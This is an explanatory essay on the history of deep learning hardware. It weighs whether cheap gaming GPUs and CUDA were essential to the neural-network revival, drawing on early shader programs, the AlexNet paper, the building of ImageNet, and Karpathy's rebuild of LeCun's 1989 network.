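# Did deep learning need gaming GPUs? The history of the hardware and the case for a world without it

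## What is claimed when gaming GPUs are called essential?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks with many layers. Today's chatbots, image generators and speech recognisers all run on it. Researchers worked out most of the basic techniques between the 1960s and the 1980s, and by the mid-1990s banks were using a neural network to read handwritten cheques. Then progress stalled, and for more than a decade most of the field preferred other methods. Neural networks came back between about 2009 and 2012. The best-known event of this revival came in 2012, when a network called AlexNet won ImageNet, a yearly contest in recognising the objects in photographs, by a wide margin. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto built AlexNet and trained it on two Nvidia graphics cards of a kind sold for PC games.

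The chip on such a card is a GPU (graphics processing unit), which performs the same calculation on many pieces of data at once. Chip makers developed it to draw images quickly. Many people now say that AI owes its revival to the gamers who paid for these chips, and some say the revival would not have happened without them. The stronger claim is about a hypothetical world in which nobody sold cheap graphics cards to gamers, and judging it requires some idea of what the cards were calculating.

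### What a neural network computes

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* (Understanding AI, 2024), the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives the example of a network that reads digits. It takes in the brightness of every pixel in a picture and puts out ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9.

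The weights start out random, so the first guesses are useless. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps. The program runs a picture of a 2 through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made "2" more probable. Then it does the same with the next picture. It finds the direction for each weight by backpropagation, which starts at the last layer and works backwards, using the chain rule of calculus to calculate each layer's error from the error at the layer after it. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised the method in 1986, though others had found it earlier.

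Almost all of this work is matrix multiplication. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, every neuron has its own weight for every input, so the layer has a million weights, which form a matrix, or table, of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. To get the layer's outputs for one example, the computer multiplies this matrix by the list of inputs. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so this takes about 2 million FLOP (floating-point operations, meaning additions or multiplications of numbers with a decimal point). *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* (2025), a chapter of the textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind researchers, gives the general formula as 2NP for N outputs and P inputs.

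Training takes more computation than guessing. On the way back the computer does two further matrix products of the same size, one to work out how to change the layer's weights and one to pass the error down to the layer below. Together with the guess, that makes 6 million FLOP per example, three times what the guess alone takes. One run through a million examples then takes 6 trillion FLOP for one modest layer. Real networks have several layers, and training usually goes through the data many times. AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers, compared with 60,000 in a network for reading documents that Yann LeCun described in 1998.

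### Why the kind of chip matters

Each of the thousand neurons in the example can be computed independently of the others, so a chip can work on all of them at the same time. A CPU (central processing unit), the general-purpose processor in every computer, is poorly suited to this because it is designed to finish individual tasks quickly, including tasks in which each step depends on the one before. An article in Communications of the ACM gives the rule of thumb that a GPU runs a single task rather slowly but a large number of independent tasks very well.

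Two chips from the late 2000s show how large the difference was. *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (2010), by Lee, Kim and colleagues at Intel, compared Intel's Core i7-960 CPU with Nvidia's GTX 280 gaming card. The blogger mrb, who thought the paper undersold the card, calculated both chips' peak speeds in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The CPU had four cores, each handling four numbers at a time, with one multiplication and one addition per cycle at 3.2 billion cycles a second, for a total of 102.4 billion FLOP/s. The card ran at only 1.3 billion cycles a second but had 240 arithmetic units to the CPU's effective sixteen. Its peak was 622 billion FLOP/s, or 933 billion counting an extra multiplication the units could sometimes do. At those speeds, the 6 trillion FLOP above would take the CPU about a minute and the card six to ten seconds.

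Chips seldom reach their peak speed because they have to fetch numbers from memory before computing on them. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the numbers arrive, in bytes per second. The i7-960 could move about 32 billion bytes a second and the GTX 280 about 141 billion. If each of the million weights takes up four bytes and the chip fetches all of them to process one example, it does 2 million FLOP on 4 million bytes, or half a FLOP per byte. At that ratio, the CPU manages about 16 billion FLOP/s and the GPU about 70 billion, and both spend most of their time waiting for data.

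The remedy is to fetch the weights once and use them on a batch of examples. With a hundred examples, the layer does 200 million FLOP for roughly 5 million bytes moved, about 40 per byte, and the arithmetic units limit the speed instead of the memory. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* (2025) calls a calculation communication-bound when moving data limits its speed and compute-bound when arithmetic does. Few other calculations improve so much with batching, which is a large part of why neural networks suit chips with many arithmetic units.

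On paper, then, the gaming card was four to nine times faster than the CPU, depending on which limit applied. Some published figures are much larger. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2014), a survey of the field's history, puts the training speed-up at fifty times or more, and Timothy Lee writes that AlexNet's two cards were hundreds of times faster than a CPU. Such figures depend heavily on how well the CPU program was written, and the Intel group wrote its paper to dispute them. The revival needed the cards far more if the true factor was a hundred than if it was five.

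### Dating the revival

Accounts differ on when the deep learning boom began. Timothy Lee dates it to AlexNet in 2012; a Princeton lecture on AI in the autumn of 2008 had left him with the impression that neural networks were a backwater. Fei-Fei Li, who led the building of ImageNet, puts the rebirth of AI at "around 2010 or 2012", according to the Computer History Museum's *Fei-Fei Li Talks AI* (2024). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, recalled on a 2025 panel that researchers at Toronto, New York University and Stanford all contacted the company at around the same time, near 2010 (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). Schmidhuber starts earlier, in 2009, when deep networks began to win official pattern-recognition contests.

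Gaming cards seem somewhat less central to the revival if it was already under way in 2009 than if it began with AlexNet. Schmidhuber credits GPU programs with many of the wins by feedforward networks, the family to which AlexNet belongs. He credits a 1990s design called LSTM with many of the wins by recurrent networks, which process sequences such as handwriting.

### What people have claimed

Sara Hooker makes the fullest argument for the importance of gaming GPUs in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Deep networks lost this lottery for about three decades. By 1989 researchers had backpropagation and had combined it with convolutional networks, the design for images that AlexNet later used. But they had to run these networks on CPUs, which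 fetch data from memory through a single narrow channel.

Some groups did build special hardware in the 1980s and 1990s, but it came to nothing, which Hooker attributes mostly to money. Several of the machines were better suited to logic programming, then in fashion, than to neural networks. The more promising neural chips needed custom silicon for every new version, researchers shared little software, and "without a consumer market" there were too few users to pay for it all. In the 2000s, in what Hooker calls a "hardware fluke", researchers began training neural networks on a chip developed for video games.

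Part of this is too strong if read literally. Hooker writes that on CPUs it "simply wasn't possible" to train deep networks with multiple layers, but LeCun's document reader had seven layers in 1998. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) describes a nine-layer network that Google trained in three days on 16,000 CPU cores. Hooker mentions the same project to point out that a year later another group did the task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. (Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, recalls repeating the experiment in 2011 on 48 GPUs.) With either number of GPUs, the argument still holds in an economic form. CPUs could train such a network, but at a price that Google could afford and a university laboratory could not.

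Hooker's essay also gives a reason to doubt that gaming GPUs were essential. CPUs improved about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2010, so quickly that the next ordinary processor often overtook a specialised one. Without graphics cards, that improvement would presumably have continued, at least for a while, and neural networks would have become practical on some later machine. Hooker does not estimate when, and concedes that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

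Others make weaker or slightly different claims. Li said in 2024 that with AlexNet "three fundamental elements of modern AI converged for the first time", namely neural networks, large collections of data, and GPU computing. Hinton said on the 2025 panel that the field needed forty years because it lacked the computing power and the data. Both treat fast computing as one necessary ingredient among others, but their remarks leave open whether the fast chips had to come from gaming.

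Timothy Lee writes that AlexNet "would not have been possible" without CUDA, the software platform Nvidia announced in 2006 for writing non-graphics programs for its GPUs. That may well be true, but AlexNet was one entry in one contest. If another network had won the following year on another machine, historians would probably describe the same revival and credit that network instead.

Schmidhuber describes video games as "a huge and competitive market that has driven down hardware prices", and says the cheaper cards sped up training. Rella's *Close to the metal* (2023) calls GPUs "instrumental" in the growth of machine learning. This is a weaker claim than calling them essential, because GPUs could have been instrumental even if other hardware would also have worked.

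Huang makes the boldest claim. "Without GeForce there would be no CUDA, without CUDA, there would be no AI," he said in a 2026 video for the 25th anniversary of the GeForce 3 gaming card, as TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO celebrates 25 years of GeForce 3* (2026) reports. In his keynote speech that March, he explained that the company carried CUDA to every computer "on the backs of GeForce", at a cost that took most of its profits (NVIDIA, *Transcript*, 2026). The story could be right, but Huang has reasons to like it. It makes his own gamble look good, and it is a kind thing to tell gamers when their cards bring in $3.7 billion a quarter against more than $62 billion from AI and server hardware, by the figures in heise online's *Jensen Huang* (2026).

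### Three strengths of claim

Taken literally, Huang's sentence means that deep learning would not have revived at all without gaming cards. Defending that claim requires showing that nothing else could ever have provided cheap computation. Google's network, which ran on 16,000 CPU cores, already makes that difficult.

A more moderate claim is that the revival would have come without gaming GPUs, but years later. The length of the delay depends on when other hardware would have matched the price-performance, or computing speed per dollar, of a 2012 gaming card. Hooker's economic argument and Schmidhuber's remark about prices both support a claim of this kind. It is the vaguest of the claims until someone estimates the delay, since two years would be very different from twenty.

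The weakest claim is that without gaming GPUs the same revival would have happened at about the same time, but with other people and other machines. In this version, a rich company with a data centre takes the place of Krizhevsky and his two cards. This is easy to imagine, but it may not be separable from the claim of delay. AlexNet persuaded sceptics partly because any laboratory could buy the same cards and try the method. A result that only Google could reproduce might have persuaded them more slowly.

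### Two worlds without gaming GPUs

"Without gaming cards" can describe two worlds. In Case A, 3D games never become a mass market, so cheap GPUs do not exist. In Case B, the same games and cards exist, but programming the cards for anything except graphics is impractical. Hooker's point about the consumer market and Schmidhuber's about prices concern Case A. Timothy Lee's claim about CUDA concerns Case B. Huang's sentence concerns both.

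The two can have different answers because different things are missing. Case A removes the chip itself and the yearly sales that paid for the next, faster one. The arithmetic then has to come from ordinary processors, supercomputer parts, or chips designed specifically for neural networks. In Case B, fast, cheap, parallel chips are on sale, but there is no practical way to program them for work other than graphics. That seems much easier to remedy. Schmidhuber dates GPU programs for neural networks to 2004, two years before CUDA, so Case B has to exclude these early workarounds and any rival company's platform, as well as CUDA.

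Still, Timothy Lee quotes the podcaster Ben Gilbert's estimate that Nvidia was spending "many billions" on the new architecture, for a scientific market worth less than that. A company without gaming profits could hardly have kept spending at that rate. This is the best argument for the first half of Huang's sentence, but it doesn't support the second half, because an outsider with a different product might have reached neural networks first. Dally traces GPU computing partly to his research at Stanford in the late 1990s on doing more arithmetic with fewer trips to memory, which his group intended for general scientific calculation as well as graphics.

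Case A is probably the worse world for neural networks, since it takes away more, but it might not be. Without a games industry, some of the engineers and money might have gone into parallel chips for science, which would have been programmable from the start. In Case B, those engineers still work on gaming cards, which remain closed.

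## What did gaming cards do for neural networks between 2004 and 2012?

The first people to run neural networks on gaming cards worked in something close to Case B. The cards were fast and cheap, but until CUDA appeared in November 2006, programmers could use them only through drawing commands, so they had to write a matrix product as if they were rendering an image.

### Matrix products dressed up as pictures

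Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, describe moving a small neural network to a gaming card, the ATI Radeon 9700 Pro, at Soongsil University in Seoul. The network found text in images. It looked at a window of 11 by 11 pixels at a time and decided whether a pixel belonged to a piece of writing, so it had to run once for every pixel of every image.

Cards of that generation ran shaders, small programs that a GPU executes for each corner point or pixel of an image. Oh and Jung stored a layer's weights as one texture, an image that games normally wrap around an object, and a large batch of inputs as another. They had the card draw a single rectangle covering the screen. The shader for the corner points matched each pixel with one row of weights and one column of inputs. The pixel shader multiplied the matching numbers in that row and column and added up the products.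 The sum, stored as the pixel's colour, was one entry of the matrix product. One more drawing pass applied the neurons' function to the result.

Oh and Jung's card was about twenty times faster than a CPU they do not name. Creating the textures took almost nine-tenths of the card's time, so the arithmetic took very little. But they used the card only to run a trained network, not to train one, which was what the revival needed.

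David Steinkraus, Ian Buck and Patrice Simard did that at Microsoft. It is hard to say which group came first. Microsoft's patent on the idea, *System and method for accelerating and optimizing the processing of machine learning*, has a priority date of 9 December 2003, four weeks before Oh and Jung's journal received their paper. Gauntt (2010) also describes a third program, written by Rolfes, from 2004.

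The Microsoft group turned to gaming cards because of bad experiences with dedicated hardware. In their 2005 paper *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard write that using such hardware for machine learning "most often ends up in disaster", and that one of them had been through several such projects. The machines were expensive, badly documented and out of date within a few years. Graphics cards were mass-market products, regularly replaced by faster ones that ran the old code.

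They also judged that neural networks would suit the cards, but rejected support vector machines (the neural network's main rival at the time), decision trees and several other machine learning methods because these fetch data from memory too often. This looks like a small, early example of Hooker's hardware lottery, though other researchers got support vector machines running on GPUs by 2008.

The network had one layer of neurons between input and output, and it learned to read the digits of MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten numerals. Even this took about twenty different shaders. Because the calculation for one pixel could not use the result for its neighbour, the program had to add up a row of numbers by shortening it step by step over several drawing passes. Nvidia's GeForce 6800 Ultra trained the network 3.3 times faster than a 3 GHz Pentium 4 when the middle layer had 1,000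 neurons, but only 1.3 times faster when it had 200. Intel's tuned mathematics library made the same Pentium 2.2 times faster than the plain program used in these comparisons, which reduced the card's best lead to about 1.5 times.

ATI's Radeon X800 ran the training seven times faster than the Pentium, but the resulting network was too inaccurate to be useful, with about twice the error rate of the one trained on the Pentium. The card stored numbers in 24 bits. Training adds up many tiny changes to the weights, and at that precision too many of them were lost to rounding.

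The next step was a convolutional network, in which a small grid of weights slides across the image, so neurons covering different parts of the image share the same weights. Kumar Chellapilla, Sidd Puri and Simard wrote one in pixel shaders for *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (2006). It trained 3.1 to 4.1 times faster than an ordinary CPU program. They also rewrote the sliding operation as one large matrix product, which made the CPU program 2.4 to 3.0 times faster when run with a tuned library.

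Microsoft's patent on this kind of program, *Training convolutional neural networks on graphics processing units*, shows how laborious the programming was. "If" instructions ran slowly, so the programmers replaced a condition with a number that was positive exactly when the condition held. Every drawing pass had a fixed overhead, so they worked out the formulas for the whole network by hand and merged them into as few passes as they could.

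This work made known methods faster but produced no new results about neural networks. A good CPU programmer could have achieved most of the speedup without a graphics card.

### Larger networks, 2008 to 2009

CUDA let people program Nvidia's newer cards in a language that resembles C. As Strigl, Kofler and Podlipnig point out in *Performance and Scalability of GPU-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, programmers no longer needed a background in computer graphics, although writing a fast program still took detailed knowledge of the chip. Jung's group in Seoul was among the early users. In *Neural Network Implementation Using CUDA and OpenMP*, Jang, Park and Jung (2008) rebuilt the text detector and made it about fifteen times faster than a CPU version. That is no better than the twentyfold speedup from 2004, though the two were measured against different CPUs. The clearer gain was in programmers'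 labour, since they no longer had to master shading languages, which Jang, Park and Jung list as one of the two main problems with the older approach.

At Stanford, Raina, Madhavan and Ng worked on deep belief networks in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009). These networks learn one layer at a time from unlabelled data and had helped to revive interest in neural networks since 2006. The published examples they looked up had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights, and they wanted a network with 100 million.

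They compared a GTX 280 card with a dual-core 3.16 GHz CPU running a highly optimised library. The card was 12.9 times faster on a small, fully connected layer and 72.6 times faster on one with 45 million weights, where it processed a million examples in 29 minutes and the CPU took almost 35 hours. Some of the increase came from the CPU taking longer per weight. From the second size they tested to the third, the number of weights rose about ninefold, the card's time rose 7.5 times and the CPU's time rose 31 times. On networks of "overlapping patches", where each group of neurons sees one part of the image and the matrices are small, the card was only about ten times faster.

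Much of their effort went into avoiding copying data to and from the card. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, of which the multiplication itself took half a per cent and copying took the rest. So they kept the weights in the card's own memory throughout training and sent over examples in large batches. Training a four-layer network with about 100 million weights then took about a day instead of several weeks.

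Their networks were at least ten times larger than any published deep belief network, but the researchers measured only running time. The experiment showed that a university group could train a network of that size, but not whether the network would perform well.

The largest speed-up of these years came from Bonn, where Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, trained convolutional networks 95 to 115 times faster on a GTX 285 than on a Core i7 940. Their CPU program used a single thread and was optimized only by the compiler, so the comparison overstates the card's advantage. Strigl and colleagues, who tuned their CPU program with Intel's libraries, found a GPU only 2 to 24 times faster.

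Still, the absolute times in Bonn mattered. For a network that took in images of 512 by 512 pixels, one training example needed 34 milliseconds on the card and 3.75 seconds on the CPU. Scherer and Behnke argued that this made it practical for the first time to use convolutional networks on photographs, but they did not demonstrate it in this paper. On NORB, a set of stereo pictures of three-dimensional objects, their network misclassified 8.6% of the test images, while LeCun's group had already reached 5.9% in 2004. The card had only 1 GB of memory, so they had to merge two kinds of layer into one to save space. GPU memory would later limit AlexNet too.

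### From speed to records, 2010 to 2011

The first discovery about neural networks themselves came from IDSIA, a research institute near Lugano. Most researchers believed that plain backpropagation failed in networks with many layers because the error signal fades as it travels back through them, which is why deep belief networks were trained layer by layer. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, suspected that deep networks only needed more training than anyone had given them. Nobody had checked because doing so would have taken weeks or months on a CPU.

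In 2010, Dan Cireșan and his colleagues trained ordinary, fully connected networks on MNIST's handwritten digits with a GTX 280. They distorted the digits slightly on every pass through the data, so the networks rarely trained on the same image twice. The best network had 12 million weights, trained for 114.5 hours, and misclassified 35 of the 10,000 test digits. The card ran the network itself 40 times faster than the Core 2 Quad CPU in the same computer, so training on the CPU alone would have taken about six months.

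The new record was only slightly better than that of the previous best method, which misread 39 digits. The finding was more important, because the network used no pre-training or convolution and its training algorithm was decades old. Schmidhuber, who was one of the authors, later credited the result mainly to the fast GPU program, in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013). Besides saving time, the card made it possible to show that deep networks could work well without those techniques, which people had wrongly doubted.

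A year later the group also trained convolutional networks on gaming cards, the GTX 480 and GTX 580 (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011, *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*). The cards were ten times as fast as a Core i7-920 CPU on small networks and more than sixty times as fast on the largest. For a large network, one pass through the training data took 35 minutes on a card and more than 35 hours on the CPU. The networks set records on NORB (2.53% error, against a previous best of 2.87%) and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories (19.51%, against 20.40%).

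The NORB figure is an average over 100 training runs. At about three hours each, these would occupy one card for twelve days. On the CPU they would have taken around two years. The repetition was useful because identical networks that started from different random weights ended up with error rates from 1.72% to 3.69%, so a single run could have been misleading. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), from the same institute, reports using the extra speed to train several networks and combine their answers.

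Two groups working on speech recognition also trained deep networks on Nvidia GPUs in these years. In 2009 Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Hinton at Toronto showed that a deep belief network could identify the basic sounds of speech more accurately than the standard statistical models. By 2011 a group at Microsoft had cut the share of misrecognised words in recorded telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. These results convinced speech researchers of the value of deep networks before AlexNet appeared.

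### How much of the change was CUDA?

The experiments fall on either side of CUDA's release, with a gap in 2007:

| Year | Experiment | Programmed in | Network | Speed-up over a CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Oh and Jung | shaders | small text detector, running only | 20 |
| 2005 | Steinkraus and colleagues | shaders | two layers of weights | 1.3–3.3 |
| 2006 | Chellapilla and colleagues | shaders | convolutional | 3.1–4.1 |
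| 2008 | Jang and colleagues | CUDA | text detector | 15 |
| 2009 | Raina and colleagues | CUDA | deep belief | 9.4–72.6 |
| 2009 | Scherer and Behnke | CUDA | convolutional | 95–115 |
| 2010 | Strigl and colleagues | CUDA | convolutional | 2–24 |
| 2010 | Cireşan and colleagues | CUDA | deep, fully connected | 40 |
| 2011 | Cireşan and colleagues | CUDA | convolutional | 10–60 |

For training, the usual speed-up over a CPU rose from about three times to somewhere in the tens. Better chips, and not just CUDA, could account for much of that rise. Steinkraus and colleagues noted in 2005 that the latest generation of GPU had doubled their speed-up, and they expected further generations to widen the gap. Three more doublings would turn 3.3 into about 26 with no change in programming, though this is a rough estimate that assumes GPUs kept pulling ahead of CPUs at the same rate. The Swiss group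 saw a smaller gain of the same kind when they moved their convolutional program from a GTX 285 to a GTX 480 and it ran two to three times faster.

CUDA's clearer effect was on who wrote the programs and what they could try. Before it, the people training networks on GPUs included Buck, a graphics specialist who had moved to Nvidia by the time the 2005 paper came out. After it, Strigl's group at Innsbruck published a paper written by three people, two of them students. The 2006 program handled one network design, whereas Cireşan's 2011 program let the user change the number of layers, their size and the connections between them. His group also stopped managing the card's memory by hand wherever they could, because newer chips had a cache that handled most of it. Since nobody knew in advance which network would work, being able to change the design easily was probably worth as much as speed.

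The shader programs matter to Case B because they show that even closed gaming cards could be programmed for work other than graphics. A determined team at a company like Microsoft could probably have trained a large convolutional network in shaders by 2012, though the code would have taken much longer to write than in CUDA, and each design change would have taken extra work. Timothy Lee's remark that AlexNet needed CUDA seems right about AlexNet, but too strong if it means that nobody could have trained deep networks on gaming cards without CUDA.

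### AlexNet

The image sets discussed so far had few pictures or small ones. The ImageNet contest had about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes training a network on all of these photographs.

AlexNet takes in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours and passes it through five convolutional layers, then three fully connected ones, the last of which outputs a probability for each of 1,000 categories. The network has 650,000 neurons and 60 million weights. Most of the weights are in the fully connected layers, and no convolutional layer holds more than 1% of them. Depth still mattered, because removing any one of the middle layers made the network's top prediction wrong about two percentage points more often.

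They split the network across two GTX 580 cards with 3 GB of memory each because it did not fit on one. Each card held half of the neurons. To save time on communication, the cards exchanged results only at certain layers. The third layer used the second layer's results from both cards, while the fourth and fifth layers used only results from their own card. The cards could exchange results quickly because they could read and write each other's memory directly, without going through the rest of the computer. The split network's error rate was 1.2 points lower than that of a one-card network with half as many neurons in each convolutional layer. In every run, the split also led the first layer on one card to learn patterns that were mostly independent of colour, while the first layer on the other card learned patterns that depended on it.

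Training took five to six days, for about 90 passes through the 1.2 million photographs. It would have taken far longer with the traditional function for a neuron's output, which flattens out for large inputs and so slows learning. Krizhevsky and colleagues instead used a function from earlier work by Vinod Nair and Hinton, which outputs zero for any negative total and leaves positive totals unchanged. A smaller test network reached the same error rate six times faster with this function. That was a bigger gain than the Swiss group got from a new generation of card, and it required no new hardware. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks without the faster function.

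They used some of the time they saved for dropout, a new technique that switches off a random half of the neurons in some layers each time the network sees an example. Dropout stops the network from memorising the training pictures, but roughly doubles the training needed. They also made more training data by cropping, mirroring and recolouring the photographs. The CPU did this while the cards trained on the previous batch, so it added no training time.

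The contest counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among an entry's five best guesses. The winning entry had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which combined several classifiers built on hand-designed image features. The winner averaged seven networks, two of which had first trained on a much larger collection of 15 million ImageNet pictures. Training the other five would take two gaming cards about a month. A single AlexNet, trained for a week on two cards, had an error rate of 18.2% and would still have won by eight points.

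Few of the methods Krizhevsky's group used were new. Backpropagation and convolution went back decades, convolutional networks had run on GPUs since 2006, and splitting the network in two resembled a design of Cireşan's, as Krizhevsky and colleagues acknowledge. Dropout was new, and so was training at this scale on photographs like these. The size of the win also stood out. The Swiss group's image records of 2010 and 2011 had each beaten the previous best by less than a percentage point, whereas Krizhevsky's group made two-fifths fewer errors than the runner-up.

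Krizhevsky's group put its GPU code for convolutional networks online at the time so that others could build on it. In March 2025, the Computer History Museum and Google, which had bought the three researchers' company in 2013, released the original 2012 source code for AlexNet.

In the paper, the researchers write that the network's size was limited by the memory on the cards and by how long they were willing to wait. They add that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets", so they expected further gains even if nobody had a new idea about networks.

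## Was computing power what had held neural networks back?

Even the people who built AlexNet saw hardware as only one limit, since they also wanted bigger datasets. Others would say the field had also needed the technical ideas that made deep networks easier to train. If data or ideas were the main obstacle, gaming cards mattered less than they seem to, and neural networks might have revived at about the same time without them.

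### Data

In the mid-2000s, collections of labelled photographs were small. Fei-Fei Li had made one of the standard ones, Caltech 101, which held about 9,000 pictures in 101 categories, and had checked them herself over a few months. When she arrived at Princeton in January 2007, she wanted a collection that covered every kind of object people commonly encounter. Her office neighbour, the linguist Christiane Fellbaum, had spent twenty years helping to build WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings (Schwarz, 2025, *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*). Li used WordNet's nouns as her list of categories.

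Finding pictures was easier than checking them. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes sending each category's name to several image search engines, with extra words from the parent category ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced an average of more than 10,000 candidates per category, but only about one in ten showed the right thing, so people had to check them all. *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017) reproduces the team's early estimate of the work. Having three people check each of 10,000 candidates in 40,000 categories would need 1.2 billion judgements, which would take one person 19 years at two a second without a break. The team started with Princeton undergraduates, but there were far too few of them. They also considered letting software do part of the sorting, but decided that a collection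 made by machine could only be as good as the algorithms of the day.

Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, had opened a couple of years earlier. Its workers cost less than Princeton undergraduates, and Li's team could hire as many as it needed and pay them only when there was work. About 49,000 people in 167 countries took part. They often disagreed, so for each category the team first had at least ten people vote on a sample of pictures, then used the results to calculate how many votes the remaining pictures needed. "Burmese cat" needed more votes than "cat". A separate group checked 80 categories for the team and found that 99.7% of the pictures were correctly labeled. According to History of Data Science's *ImageNet a pioneering vision for computers*, the collection had no images in July 2008, three million that December and 11 million by April 2010.

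None of this work depended on GPUs, and Li was hardly thinking about neural networks, so ImageNet would presumably have appeared in 2009 in Case A too, the world with no mass market for 3D games. It could hardly have come much earlier, because it required a web full of photographs, search engines to find them and a cheap way to hire thousands of people for a few minutes each. Timothy Lee argues in Understanding AI that LeCun could not have built AlexNet in the 1990s even with a big enough supercomputer, because he would not have had the pictures. A lack of data therefore did limit the recognition of objects in photographs until about 2009.

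No neural network won either of the two contests that followed. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes the entries. In 2010 a team from the Japanese company NEC won by feeding hand-designed image features into a support vector machine, with an error rate of 28.2%. The 2010 runner-up won in 2011 with a similar method and, by Li's account, barely improved on the earlier result. The number of entries fell from 35 to 29, and Li began to wonder whether she had lost her bet on data.

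The two contests are weaker evidence than they look, because nobody entered a deep network until 2012. They suggest that a large dataset was not enough to greatly improve the rival methods. GPUs don't seem to have been enough either, since the winners of a 2011 side contest in locating objects trained their support vector machine on a GPU.

The years after 2012 are more informative because the contest's training pictures stayed the same. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error rate fell from 16.4% for AlexNet (using only networks trained on the contest's own pictures) to 2.25% in 2017. The same 1.2 million photographs could therefore support much better results than AlexNet's. For handwritten digits, data had stopped being the obstacle long before. MNIST dates from 1998, but Cireşan's group set its record on it only in 2010. Olga Russakovsky, who helped to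 run the contest, told Schwarz that "without the data, you can't get the results". That is fair for photographs, but it does not explain why the digit record took twelve years.

### Ideas

The technical changes people most often credit are rectified linear units, better starting weights and dropout. The first two help keep signals from fading or blowing up as they pass through many layers.

At every layer, backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of the neurons' output function. The slope of the logistic curve, one of the traditional functions, is never more than 0.25, so over five layers these slopes alone shrink the signal to at most 0.25⁵, about a thousandth of its original size. AlexNet instead used the rectified linear unit (ReLU), whose slope is 1 for every positive input, so the error passes through those neurons without shrinking. Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden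 Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, report that many people consider this change essential to the revival. Kunihiko Fukushima had used the same function in a model of vision in 1969, and Nair and Hinton introduced it to their kind of deep network in 2010.

Starting weights matter for a similar reason. If a neuron adds up *n* inputs, each multiplied by a random weight with variance *v*, the variance of its total is about *nv* times that of an input. With 1,000 inputs and weights of typical size 0.01, *nv* is 0.1, and after five such layers the signal shrinks to about a three-hundredth of its original size. With weights of typical size 0.1, it grows about three-hundredfold. Setting *v* close to 1/*n* keeps the signal near its original size. Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal published a rule of this kind in 2010, but LeCun's 1989 network already scaled its starting weights by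 the number of inputs.

Dropout came last, from Hinton's group in 2012. Cireşan's digit network had set its record two years earlier without dropout or ReLU.

Someone could have thought of any of these without a computer. It is harder to say whether someone with a slow computer could have found out that they were worth using, but one experiment offers some evidence.

### A 1989 network on a 2022 laptop

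In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network that LeCun's group had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from zip codes. The network had only 9,760 weights and was trained on 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. The original training took three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation. Karpathy's version took about 90 seconds on the CPU of a MacBook Air, roughly 3,000 times faster. Training on an Nvidia A100 data-centre GPU was slower than on the laptop, probably because the network was so small and trained on one example at a time.

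The original images were lost, so he made substitutes by shrinking MNIST digits. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, against 102 for the original. Then he added methods from the following 33 years one at a time, keeping each as he added the next. The last column of the table is an estimate of how long each run would have taken on the 1989 workstation, scaled from the three days the original took.

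| Version | Passes through the data | Test digits misread | Time on the 1989 workstation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 23 | 82 | 3 days |
| Modern measure of error | 23 | 87 | 3 days |
| Modern training algorithm | 23 | 72 | 3 days |
| Digits shifted by up to a pixel | 60 | 43 | 8 days |
| Dropout and ReLU | 80 | 32 | almost 12 days |
| Copy of the 1989 network, seven times the data | 100 | 54 | 3 months |

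Newer methods cut the errors by about 60%, and more data alone cut them by a third. Using both, Karpathy got the errors down to 24. So a lack of data and ideas had limited the 1989 network, and a researcher who had either could have done noticeably better at the time. But nearly every gain took more computing. The runs with new methods would have taken about a month on the workstation, and the run with more data about three months. These figures leave out his failed experiments, such as a miniature version of a much newer network design.

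When Karpathy swapped in ReLU without dropout, it made no substantial difference. A researcher who had tried it on this network in 1989 would probably have abandoned it, although it greatly sped up AlexNet's training two decades later. Several later inventions, including ones that steady the signals inside very deep networks, also matter only in much larger networks. Dropout did help the small network, so someone patient enough for runs four times as long could probably have found it on slow machines. Karpathy judged that going further would have required a bigger network and therefore a bigger computer.

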